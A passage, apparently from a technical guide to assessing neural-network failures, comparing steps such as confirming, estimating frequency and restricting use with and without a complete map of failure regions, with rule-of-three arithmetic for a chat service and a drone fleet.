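Most of the steps still work without a complete map, but they give weaker results:

| Step | With a complete map | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the failure | Run the deployed network on a point from each box | Reproduce the failure that somebody observed |
| Judge its severity | Simulate entries into the region | Work out the worst plausible result |
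| Estimate its frequency | Count recorded entries into the region | Count failures in use, or apply the rule of three if there are none |
| Limit the system's use | Exclude the region and little else | Exclude a whole subject, place or group of users |
| Hand over | Compare each input with the stored boxes | Use a classifier, which can miss failures |
| Check a changed network | Prove the property over the whole domain | Repeat the old tests and add new ones |

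Estimating frequency is especially difficult for a system with many users. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could then have up to 30,000 failures daily, even if the tests matched real use perfectly.

Without a map, it is also hard to know when to lift a restriction. Suppose the drone developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new network causes a near-collision in fewer than 1 of 100,000 encounters. The developer would need 300,000 encounters without a near-collision, which would take the whole fleet a year and a half of flying. Lifting the restriction for only a tenth of the drones exposes fewer people to the risk, but collecting the same evidence would then take 15 years. A developer who cannot wait that long has to rely partly on simulation,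 and should keep the fallback running after the restriction ends.
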